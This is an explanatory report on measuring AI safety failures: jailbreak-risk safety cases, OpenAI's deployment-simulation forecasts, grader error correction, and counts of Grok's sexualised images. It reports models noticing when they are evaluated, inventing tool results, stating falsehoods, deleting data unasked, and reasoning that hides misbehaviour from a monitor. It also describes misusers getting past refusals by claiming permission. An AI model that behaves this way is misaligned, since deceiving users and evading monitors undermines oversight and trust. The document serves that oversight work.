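An estimate made before release can go out of date as more people look for flaws. The example developer therefore releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below *T*, keeps the red team working throughout deployment, and corrects the system within a month if the estimate is heading above *T*. The correction might be a better filter or, in an extreme case, restricted access to the assistant.

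To check whether a month is quick enough, the safety case simulates the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a method that works on any request and takes no skill to use. In the simulation, novices begin their attempts at random times. When the jailbreak appears, the safeguards stop working altogether, and each novice continues at the pace of someone using an assistant without safeguards. In the example run, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, which leaves time for a one-month response.

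None of the paper's example figures comes from a measurement of a real deployment:

| Figure | What it describes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Less than $30,000 | A novice's money | Assumed as part of the definition |
| More than two weeks | Minimum length of an attempt, and minimum time to succeed | Assumed |
| Three requests a day | The most answers a novice can use | Assumed; attributed to imaginary experts |
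| 24 hours | Interval between patches | Assumed |
| One month | Time to respond to rising risk | Assumed; the paper calls it arbitrary |
| Three months | Delay before risk crosses the threshold | Simulated from example inputs |

Different inputs would give a different delay, so the three months isn't a finding. In the invented example above, someone who started on the day the jailbreak appeared could succeed 20 days later, before the month was over. Clymer and colleagues accept that their method doesn't suit harms that need only a few requests or a few days, and leave those for future work. Some cyberattacks could be in this category.

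### What the red team can't supply

The safety case takes several of its inputs from expert judgement or from the imaginary developer's own plans. Some of them describe how users and staff behave after release, and a company can check these only by running the system:

- **Attempts.** The number of people who attempt misuse each year determines *a*. The company can count the attempts it detects, which gives a minimum.
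- **Persistence.** Account histories could show how long misusers keep trying before they give up, which bears on *f*(*t*), but only if the company can recognise the same person on a second account.
- **Bans.** The test notifies a red-team member of a ban according to the rules. In practice a human reviewer may take days to reach the case, and the misuser can carry on in the meantime.
- **Patches.** Retraining every 24 hours helps only after somebody has noticed the jailbreak. The delay that matters starts when a misuser first uses it, so the company also has to measure its time to detection.
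- **Coverage.** The safety case assumes that the tested safeguards are no stronger than the deployed ones. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of AI assistants for biology, similarly concludes that evaluators should test the whole route by which users reach the model, instead of one named control.

Some companies already recognise the need for this kind of evidence. OpenAI's safety framework says robustness can be judged by red teaming and by how often monitoring and user reports have revealed jailbreaks in past deployments, among other methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework only 25% for proof that its measures are sufficient, partly because OpenAI presented these assessments as possibilities without committing to carry them out.

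The real misuse that investigators observe can also differ considerably from a red-team exercise. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, reports that the misusers it observed used no sophisticated tricks. Most of the time they told the model that they had permission, and it complied. When one misuser's model refused, they switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Another misuser's model refused only after the attack software was finished.

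These cases suggest that a safeguard that takes an expert weeks to defeat may be failing against people who make no effort, if it accepts an unsupported claim of permission. They concern ordinary cybercrime, so they don't show that someone planning a catastrophe would make as little effort. The switch to another model also affects the estimate, because harm that a misuser could have done just as easily with an uncensored model belongs in the calculation for "no assistant". A developer who leaves such models out will overstate the uplift from its own.

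Like an attack success rate, the uplift model would leave out the legitimate requests that the assistant refuses, even if its inputs were perfect. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, recommends that companies publish false-positive rates on harmless prompts as well as the results of attacks, and report whether the safeguards are adequate for each major form of deployment.

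## OpenAI's forecasts from ordinary conversations

Another way to test a model before release is to give it conversations that people have already had, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with a released model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often that reply was bad. They used the counts to forecast how common each failure will be, and OpenAI can check the forecasts once the model is in use.

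### The five steps

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the team writes fixed instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
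5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the team compares the two rates.

Suppose a user asked the older model to fix a spreadsheet and then to look up an exchange rate. The simulation keeps the conversation through the exchange rate request and replaces the older model's answer with one from the new model. If the new model claims to have searched the web when it hasn't, the grader should flag the reply.

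Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it did in recent use. Testers who write a list of attacks have to guess these proportions.

### Twenty failures in the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. Over half came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use.

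OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results. GPT-5 Thinking graded every reply.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts publicly before release, then improved the simulation after release and registered final ones on 20 April 2026. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day.

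A forecast is useful only if it beats something simpler, so the team compared it with two alternatives. One assumes that each failure will be as common as it was with the previous model. The other uses the "Production Benchmarks" described earlier, OpenAI's test of deliberately difficult prompts. This test covers only nine of the disallowed-content categories, and its failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary use. To convert them, the team fitted a line for each category,

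log(real rate) = *a* · log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + *b*

using the three earlier models, and read off a value for GPT-5.4. Three points are very few for estimating two unknowns, so one unusual release can move the line a long way.

### Predicting the direction of a change

The simplest thing to know for a release decision is whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues tested predictions of this for failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. In the nine categories that both methods cover, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

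The 92% figure excludes smaller changes. If these count too, the score in the nine categories is 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the difficult prompts. The key points at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* give the 92% without mentioning any conditions.

Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts concerned extremism. Every model had a perfect score on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 correct predictions against 7 of 10. The perfect scores are still a weakness of the test, because the rate of extremist replies in ordinary use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, and a test that every model passes can't detect that increase.

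### Predicting the rate

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, that means a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than this and some much worse:

| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
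|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts the model's own reasoning says are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method did best in the first row, where the rate of false claims about tools tripled and the simulation forecast the new rate almost exactly. It did worst in the last row, on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That forecast was 21 times too low, and it put the rate below GPT-5.2's when the rate had actually tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

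Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because some failures are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that puts them in roughly the right order will have a high correlation. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is just under 0.9 both for the simulation and for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

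The team's registered test of accuracy used a score called negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the real count is if the forecast is correct. With a forecast rate *p*, and *K* failures in *N* replies, the score is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)) / *N*

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (*p* = 0.66, where *p* is now the usual measure of statistical significance). The hypothesis that it would beat the previous model's rates therefore got no support.

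Common failures carry the most weight in this average, and a few of them determine the result. The simulation comes out ahead if false statements of fact are excluded, but falls further behind if false claims about tools are excluded instead. The registered files also listed GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a typing error that made the simulation look better than it was until the team corrected it.

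The simulation scored better than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories and on average (*p* = 0.047). But the team found and corrected a mistake in that comparison after seeing the outcomes, and says the result shouldn't count as confirmation. For the forecasts made before release, *p* was 0.13.

OpenAI defends the method by arguing that the categories with large changes matter most. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to it than the previous model's rate was in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the rate changed less. The argument is fair, because a forecast of no change can't warn of a rise. But nobody knows before release which categories will change. If the simulation shows a sharp rise, the company has to decide whether it is real or one of the method's occasional large errors, and OpenAI acknowledges that this doubt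 makes the results less useful for release decisions.

### Two sources of error

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. Williams and colleagues separated these by running GPT-5.4 through the simulation again, this time on conversations from its own period of use. For each failure they then had three rates:

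- *A*, the real rate with GPT-5.4 in use
- *B*, the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations
- *C*, the simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast

The total error is *A*/*C* = (*A*/*B*) × (*B*/*C*). *A* and *B* are measured on the same model and the same kind of conversation, so *A*/*B* reflects the simulated environment. *B* and *C* are measured in the same environment and differ only in the conversations.

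In an invented example, the environment halves the measured rate from 40 to 20, and the older conversations raise it by a quarter, to 25. The forecast is then too low by a factor of 1.6, whereas the environment's error alone would make it too low by a factor of 2. Errors also partly cancelled in the real data.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 rather than 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's. They have since changed that software. This is encouraging because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what its users will do.

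But conversations change over time. For a typical category, the failure rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Changes to the hidden instructions that OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. The team sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but now thinks the most recent ones might have been a better choice.

### New failures and rare ones

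The third step searches for new kinds of failure, because counting only covers those somebody has thought to count. In the period studied, OpenAI knew of one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. The team's audit found it in a simulation of that release. This evidence is limited, as the team acknowledges, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour that the team already knew about.

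For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kinds of failure. To estimate what this rules out, the team assumed that the audit would detect any new failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and that there are at most ten new kinds. A failure with a rate of 0.00286% would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies on average, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The team could therefore rule out new failures above that rate with 95% confidence, if the audit is as reliable as they assumed.

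OpenAI doesn't expect the simulations to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, so OpenAI keeps red-teaming for such cases. A future version could deliberately include more risky conversations and then correct the rates, but that wouldn't help with dangers arising only from new abilities that old conversations didn't involve.

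### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, reports in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how it would be graded. In 14%, it showed awareness that the test was about its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Apollo Research couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in these tests than elsewhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

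This error would make an attack test or a benchmark too optimistic. Real conversations should reduce it, since they don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from six kinds of conventional test as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The conventional tests were often recognizable from their format, for example because they posed exam questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

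The team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs of metagaming, researchers' term for a model thinking about oversight. It found them in 62% to 76% of samples from the two groups of alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. The rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

### Agents and simulated tools

An AI agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, editing files or sending requests over a network. The simulation can't easily recreate the state of all the systems these calls reach, and giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

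OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to the coding agent Codex. To judge realism, it showed a GPT-5.4 model two versions of the same final turn, one real and one simulated, and asked the model to pick the real one. At first the model chose the simulated version only 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the tool simulator the original record of the task, the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Once the simulator had all of these, the model chose the simulated version 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

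Rates of misbehaviour are a better check than whether a simulation fools one judge, since it can do that without matching real behaviour. When the team simulated GPT-5.4 on its own tasks, OpenAI said the rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. The original record probably helps most when the new model acts much like the old one, because a model that acts differently needs responses that nobody recorded.

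OpenAI has since used the method on newer agents. It replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and compared the results with GPT-5.6 Sol's on the same tasks. OpenAI's monitor found serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

That halving may overstate the improvement. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model had voiced such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour less often than Sol's does. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor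 missed.

### A version for outsiders

Only OpenAI has its users' conversations, so nobody else can repeat these forecasts. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a substitute that anyone can download. WildChat is a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. The team had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last reply in each of 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

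Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given failure 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but far from reliable. An outside tester can use these forecasts to help judge whether a failure rate is closer to one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand, but they may not help in comparing two similar models.

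Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where public chats fail as a substitute. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one, although no such tool existed when those conversations took place. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had two user messages or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Errors were about 37 times as large on six types of agent-related failure, such as promising to work in the background, as on the other types.

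Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders use to judge deception. When Williams and colleagues hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the reasoning, as expected when most of the evidence for concealment is there.

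Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates high-stakes test scenarios, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll don't know why. The WildChat results may reflect something that also affects high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They add that GPT-5.4, as an OpenAI model, might favour OpenAI models when judging.

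### What the forecasts leave out

The forecasts cover only some uses of ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues could use conversations only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, access through the programming interface and Temporary Chat. Someone planning serious misuse has obvious reasons to use ChatGPT in ways the forecasts don't cover.

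The simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, the team saw no meaningful gain from simulating more replies, but the forecast doesn't include what happens if the new model refuses and a real user rephrases the request or splits it up.

Agreement between forecast and outcome doesn't show that the graders are right. The same graders label both sets of replies, so one that misses half of all harassment will miss about half each time, and the two rates will still match. Correcting for such errors requires checking the grader separately. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a simulation suggesting that GPT-5.5 would state more false facts than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI thinks that removing identifying details from the conversations may have produced false alarms. OpenAI calls the method "still experimental" in the same document.

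OpenAI published its first forecasts in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and said they covered the model alone. It expected lower rates in the real product, where other safeguards also operate. For harassment, the forecast was 46.6 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 63.4. Filters don't create harassment, so the forecast must have been too low for other reasons, but the comparison can't show how much the filters stopped. Sheahan and Carroll, by contrast, write that they measured both WildChat and real use with the full set of safeguards running.

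Even a perfect forecast of the complete product would show only how much harmful output gets past the safeguards. Suppose 63 replies in 100,000 contain harassment. Perhaps 70 users asked for it and the safeguards stopped seven of them, or perhaps 6,300 asked and the safeguards stopped 99%. The prevalence is the same in both cases, and in the second it doesn't show whether the model refused or a filter blocked the reply. Finding out which safeguard stopped the harassment requires comparing the product with and without each one.

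## Counting failures after release in ChatGPT and Grok

Once people are using a model, companies and outsiders can count its failures as well as forecast them. The company can do this best, because it can search private conversations and knows how many there are. Outsiders usually see only what users make public, but they don't have to rely on the company's figures. OpenAI has published its own count of ChatGPT conversations in which users show signs of distress. Several outside groups have counted the sexualised images that Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted on the social network X.

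### Signs of distress in ChatGPT

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how common such conversations are:

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
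|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. On a service with 100 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 150,000 people.

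These figures describe the users. A safeguard fails when someone in distress gets a bad reply, and OpenAI published only relative changes in how often that happens. It estimates that, compared with the GPT-5 version of 15 August, replies falling short of its guidelines became 65% less common in live conversations about severe mental health symptoms and in those about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. A 65% fall could mean that bad replies went from 10% to 3.5% of the total, or from 1% to 0.35%. The figure for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced with the new model.

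OpenAI also ran two kinds of tests on difficult conversations. An automated grader scored the new model and the previous GPT-5 on more than 1,000 conversations in each area, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared the new model with the older GPT-4o.

| Area | Fall in bad replies, live traffic | Bad replies in the automated test | Fall in bad replies, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 65% | 73% to 8% | 39% |
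| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 3% | 42% |

All three measures improved in every area, but by different amounts. Failure rates in the automated tests fell by 89%, 61% and 94%, a much larger improvement than the live estimate in two of the three areas. Like OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, these tests concentrate on difficult conversations, so their failure rates don't represent normal traffic. The clinicians' percentages also aren't directly comparable with the others because they use a different older model as the baseline.

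OpenAI used its written guidelines both to train the model and to track its performance. A model trained this way might learn to satisfy the guidelines without being equally helpful to people, so the clinicians' judgement is a useful check. The check is only partly independent because the same network of clinicians also wrote ideal replies and advised on the approach. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies. If they all made random errors, equally often in each direction, each would be right about 82% to 87% of the time. But some of the disagreement may be over replies that have no single correct assessment.

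OpenAI has since worked on risks that become clear only over several messages. In May 2026, it reported that users in its internal testing had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without what it calls safety summaries. This is some evidence that the summaries don't make ordinary conversations worse.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce a rate of 0.01% even if no user showed signs of psychosis. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, and that small differences in method can change the estimates considerably. But its post doesn't include the classifier's error rates, so readers can't work out how much of the 0.01% might be false positives.

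False flags can distort counts of users even more than counts of messages. If a company counts every user with at least one flagged message, and its classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, about 0.1% of people who send 100 messages a week will have a false flag each week. That is more than the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania.

A company that knows its grader's error rates can correct for them. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it correctly leaves alone. In these terms, the earlier formula for a judge's errors gives the share of replies that the grader flags, *q*, when the true failure rate is *p*:

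*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving it for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9998 flags 60 of 200,000 replies. The observed rate is 30 per 100,000, but the corrected rate is

*p* = (0.0003 + 0.9998 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9998 − 1) = 0.0001 / 0.7998 ≈ 0.000125

or 12.5 per 100,000. That corresponds to 25 real failures, of which the grader caught 20 and missed five. The other 40 flags were on acceptable replies.

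The correction requires very accurate estimates of the grader's error rates. If the specificity is 0.9997, the corrected rate is zero, and if it is 0.9999, the rate is 25 per 100,000. To estimate the specificity, people could label a large set of acceptable replies and count how many the grader flags. If it flagged 20 out of 100,000, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 31 false flags, so the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to about 22 per 100,000. The original 60 flags are also subject to random error, which would leave a range of roughly 4 to 23 per 100,000 even if the company knew the specificity exactly.

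Having people check the 60 flagged replies is usually cheaper. If they confirm 20 as real failures, the company no longer needs to know the grader's specificity and only has to allow for the failures the grader missed. Dividing 20 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 25 failures, as before. This works only if the people checking are reliable, and OpenAI's clinicians disagreed on about a quarter of the replies they assessed. Those replies came from difficult conversations, though, and people would probably agree more often on ordinary ones.

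### Three million images

Failures were so common in Grok's public images that they were easy to sample. Grok has an account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photo and it posts the result publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photos or put them in bikinis.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced about 3.0 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, or 190 a minute. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok produced on X in that period, and an AI tool labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised. An AI-assisted search followed by a manual check found 101 sexualised images of children in the sample, which implies about 23,000 among the 4.6 million.

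Each image in the sample stands for about 231 on X. Random sampling error for the larger figure is about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on 101 images, and its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The labelling tool is a bigger source of doubt about the three million. The Center gives it an F1 score of 95%, where F1 combines precision with recall (another name for sensitivity):

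F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Two tools can get the same score even if one mostly flags images wrongly and the other mostly misses them. If all the errors were false flags, the true share of sexualised images would be about 59%, and if they were all missed images, it would be about 72%. The total could therefore be from 2.7 million to 3.3 million, a range about ten times as wide as the one from sampling error. For images of children, the manual check should have removed most false flags, but it couldn't recover images that the search had missed, so that estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

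A second count, by the New York Times, nearly agrees with the Center's on sexualised images of women. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's 4.4 million image posts over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether each image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center's count of three million also includes men and children. Almost two million of those images showed women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, which is about 43% of all the images in the Center's study.

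The Center didn't collect the requests or the original photos, so it can't tell how many people had consented or were already wearing swimwear. Its definition includes underwear and swimwear as well as sexual positions, and some of these images would be unobjectionable if the person had agreed. Without the requests, the Center can also report only prevalence, not a miss rate.

*AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European organisation AI Forensics, covers 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 of the images, collected between 25 December and 1 January. About 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics said in an earlier report on the data that it had confirmed its automated percentages by checking 100 images by hand. A sample of that size can confirm a figure near 50% only to within about ten percentage points, but that is enough to show that such images were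 common.

AI Forensics also found that simple, direct requests were enough, so users didn't have to get around a safeguard. It argues that the system "worked as intended". If so, the three million images are better evidence that xAI lacked a safeguard than that an existing one failed. A red team looking for clever jailbreaks could have missed that ordinary requests worked.

X and xAI didn't respond to requests for comment from Conger and colleagues. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement doesn't contradict the Center's estimate, which counts images without nudity, such as those of children in swimwear.

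The Center also checked whether X had taken down the 101 images of children. The magazine Holyrood reports that 29 were still public on 15 January. This check measures a later safeguard, removing harmful content, which can fail even after a company has stopped its model from making more.

### After X restricted Grok

Around 9 January, X limited image generation on its platform to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10% by 13–14 January.

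The fall is too large to be chance, but its cause is less clear. It happened before X's announcement, so X may have introduced the block earlier than it said, or the limit to paying users may have had a large effect. Verified users made 22% of the images before that limit and nearly all of them afterwards, so the people making requests had changed as well as the rules.

The number of images Grok made also matters, because harm can fall when people make fewer requests, even if each request is as likely to succeed as before. Conger and colleagues report that Grok made 311,762 images in the nine days before the surge and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. They also report that the restriction to paying users reduced the number significantly.

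Reuters measured something closer to the miss rate. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that nine Reuters journalists gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. On 14–16 January, Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%). In 31 of those 45, the journalists had told Grok that the person was especially vulnerable.

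Reuters' figure of 82% is the share of requests Grok granted when it should have refused, while AI Forensics' figure of less than 10%, from the same week, is the share of published images that showed minimal attire. If five of every 100 image requests asked for someone to be undressed, and Grok refused only one of those five, it would fail on 80% of the harmful requests, but only about 4% of the images it made would be harmful. The two organisations may also have tested different routes to the model, which could affect the results because X's restrictions didn't extend to Grok's own app and website.

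When Reuters repeated the exercise on 27–28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%). Reuters couldn't determine whether the fall was due to a change in the model, a change in policy or chance. A standard significance test gives a *p*-value of about 0.10, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in ten if nothing had changed. The evidence of improvement is weaker than this suggests, because the test assumes that the prompts were independent and some were follow-ups in the same conversation.

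Only seven of the 24 prompts that produced no sexualised image of the person led to a message calling the request inappropriate. In other cases Grok gave no response, returned a generic error or made a picture of somebody else. A tester who records all 24 as refusals may therefore be counting some technical faults as successful safeguards. xAI responded to Reuters only with a stock message, "Legacy Media Lies".

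Problems continued later in the year. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) describes a June investigation by WIRED, after which xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found in September that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material. These findings are strong evidence that the safeguards still fail, but estimating whether failures have become rarer would require another random sample like the Center's.

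### When a sample contains no failures

Reuters tried identical or nearly identical prompts on ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. Their failure rate in the test was zero, but their true rate could be higher. As with repeated attacks, if *p* is the true rate, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

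(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If one of the rivals had received all 55 prompts from Reuters' first batch, its failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 5.4%.

Rare failures require large samples. To show that a failure occurs in fewer than one reply in 100,000, a company would need 300,000 randomly chosen replies without a single case. If its grader catches only 80% of real failures, the company would need 375,000. The sample also has to come from the traffic being measured, because a company can't learn how the model responds to someone who is suicidal from 300,000 harmless questions about cooking.

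This makes replies to users in distress hard to check with a purely random sample. Suppose a company wants to show that fewer than 1% of replies to messages with signs of psychosis are bad. It needs at least 300 such messages, and if they make up 0.01% of the total, it has to draw about three million messages at random to find them.

### Sampling more heavily where failures are likely

The company can save most of this effort by using a classifier to find the conversations most likely to contain failures and sampling more of those. It then has to weight each sampled conversation by the number of conversations it represents, to correct for the imbalance.

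In an invented example, a service has 10 million conversations and reviewers have time to read 10,000. A classifier gives 1% of the conversations a high risk score. The reviewers read 5,000 from each group:

| Risk score | Conversations | Read | Weight | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Low | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 1,980 | 0 | 0 |

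With the weights, the estimate is 5,000 failures in 10 million conversations, or 50 per 100,000. The reviewers found failures in 2.5% of the conversations they read, but that rate doesn't apply to the service as a whole because half the sample came from the riskiest 1%.

The zero in the second row doesn't show that the low-risk conversations contained no failures. Reviewers read 5,000 of them, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/5,000, which allows for up to 5,940 failures in that group. The true overall rate could be more than double the estimate. If reviewers had instead read 10,000 conversations chosen at random, they would have expected about five failures, and finding exactly five would give a range of 16 to 117 per 100,000. Weighted sampling raises the lower end to about 44 but leaves the upper end at around 110. To reduce the upper end, reviewers would have to read more conversations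 that the classifier rated low-risk.

The low-risk group is worth reading, even though it contains thousands of harmless conversations, because without it the estimate can't include any failure that the classifier doesn't recognise. OpenAI could reweight its tests on difficult conversations in the same way only if it knew how likely each conversation was to enter the test.

### When the traffic changes

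All these methods rely on a classifier or grader whose error rates may change when people use the product differently. In the earlier example with 60 flags, suppose the specificity falls from 0.9998 to 0.9997 because users have started writing more fiction about crime. The number of flags rises to about 80. If the company continues to assume a specificity of 0.9998, its corrected failure rate doubles from 12.5 to 25 per 100,000, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

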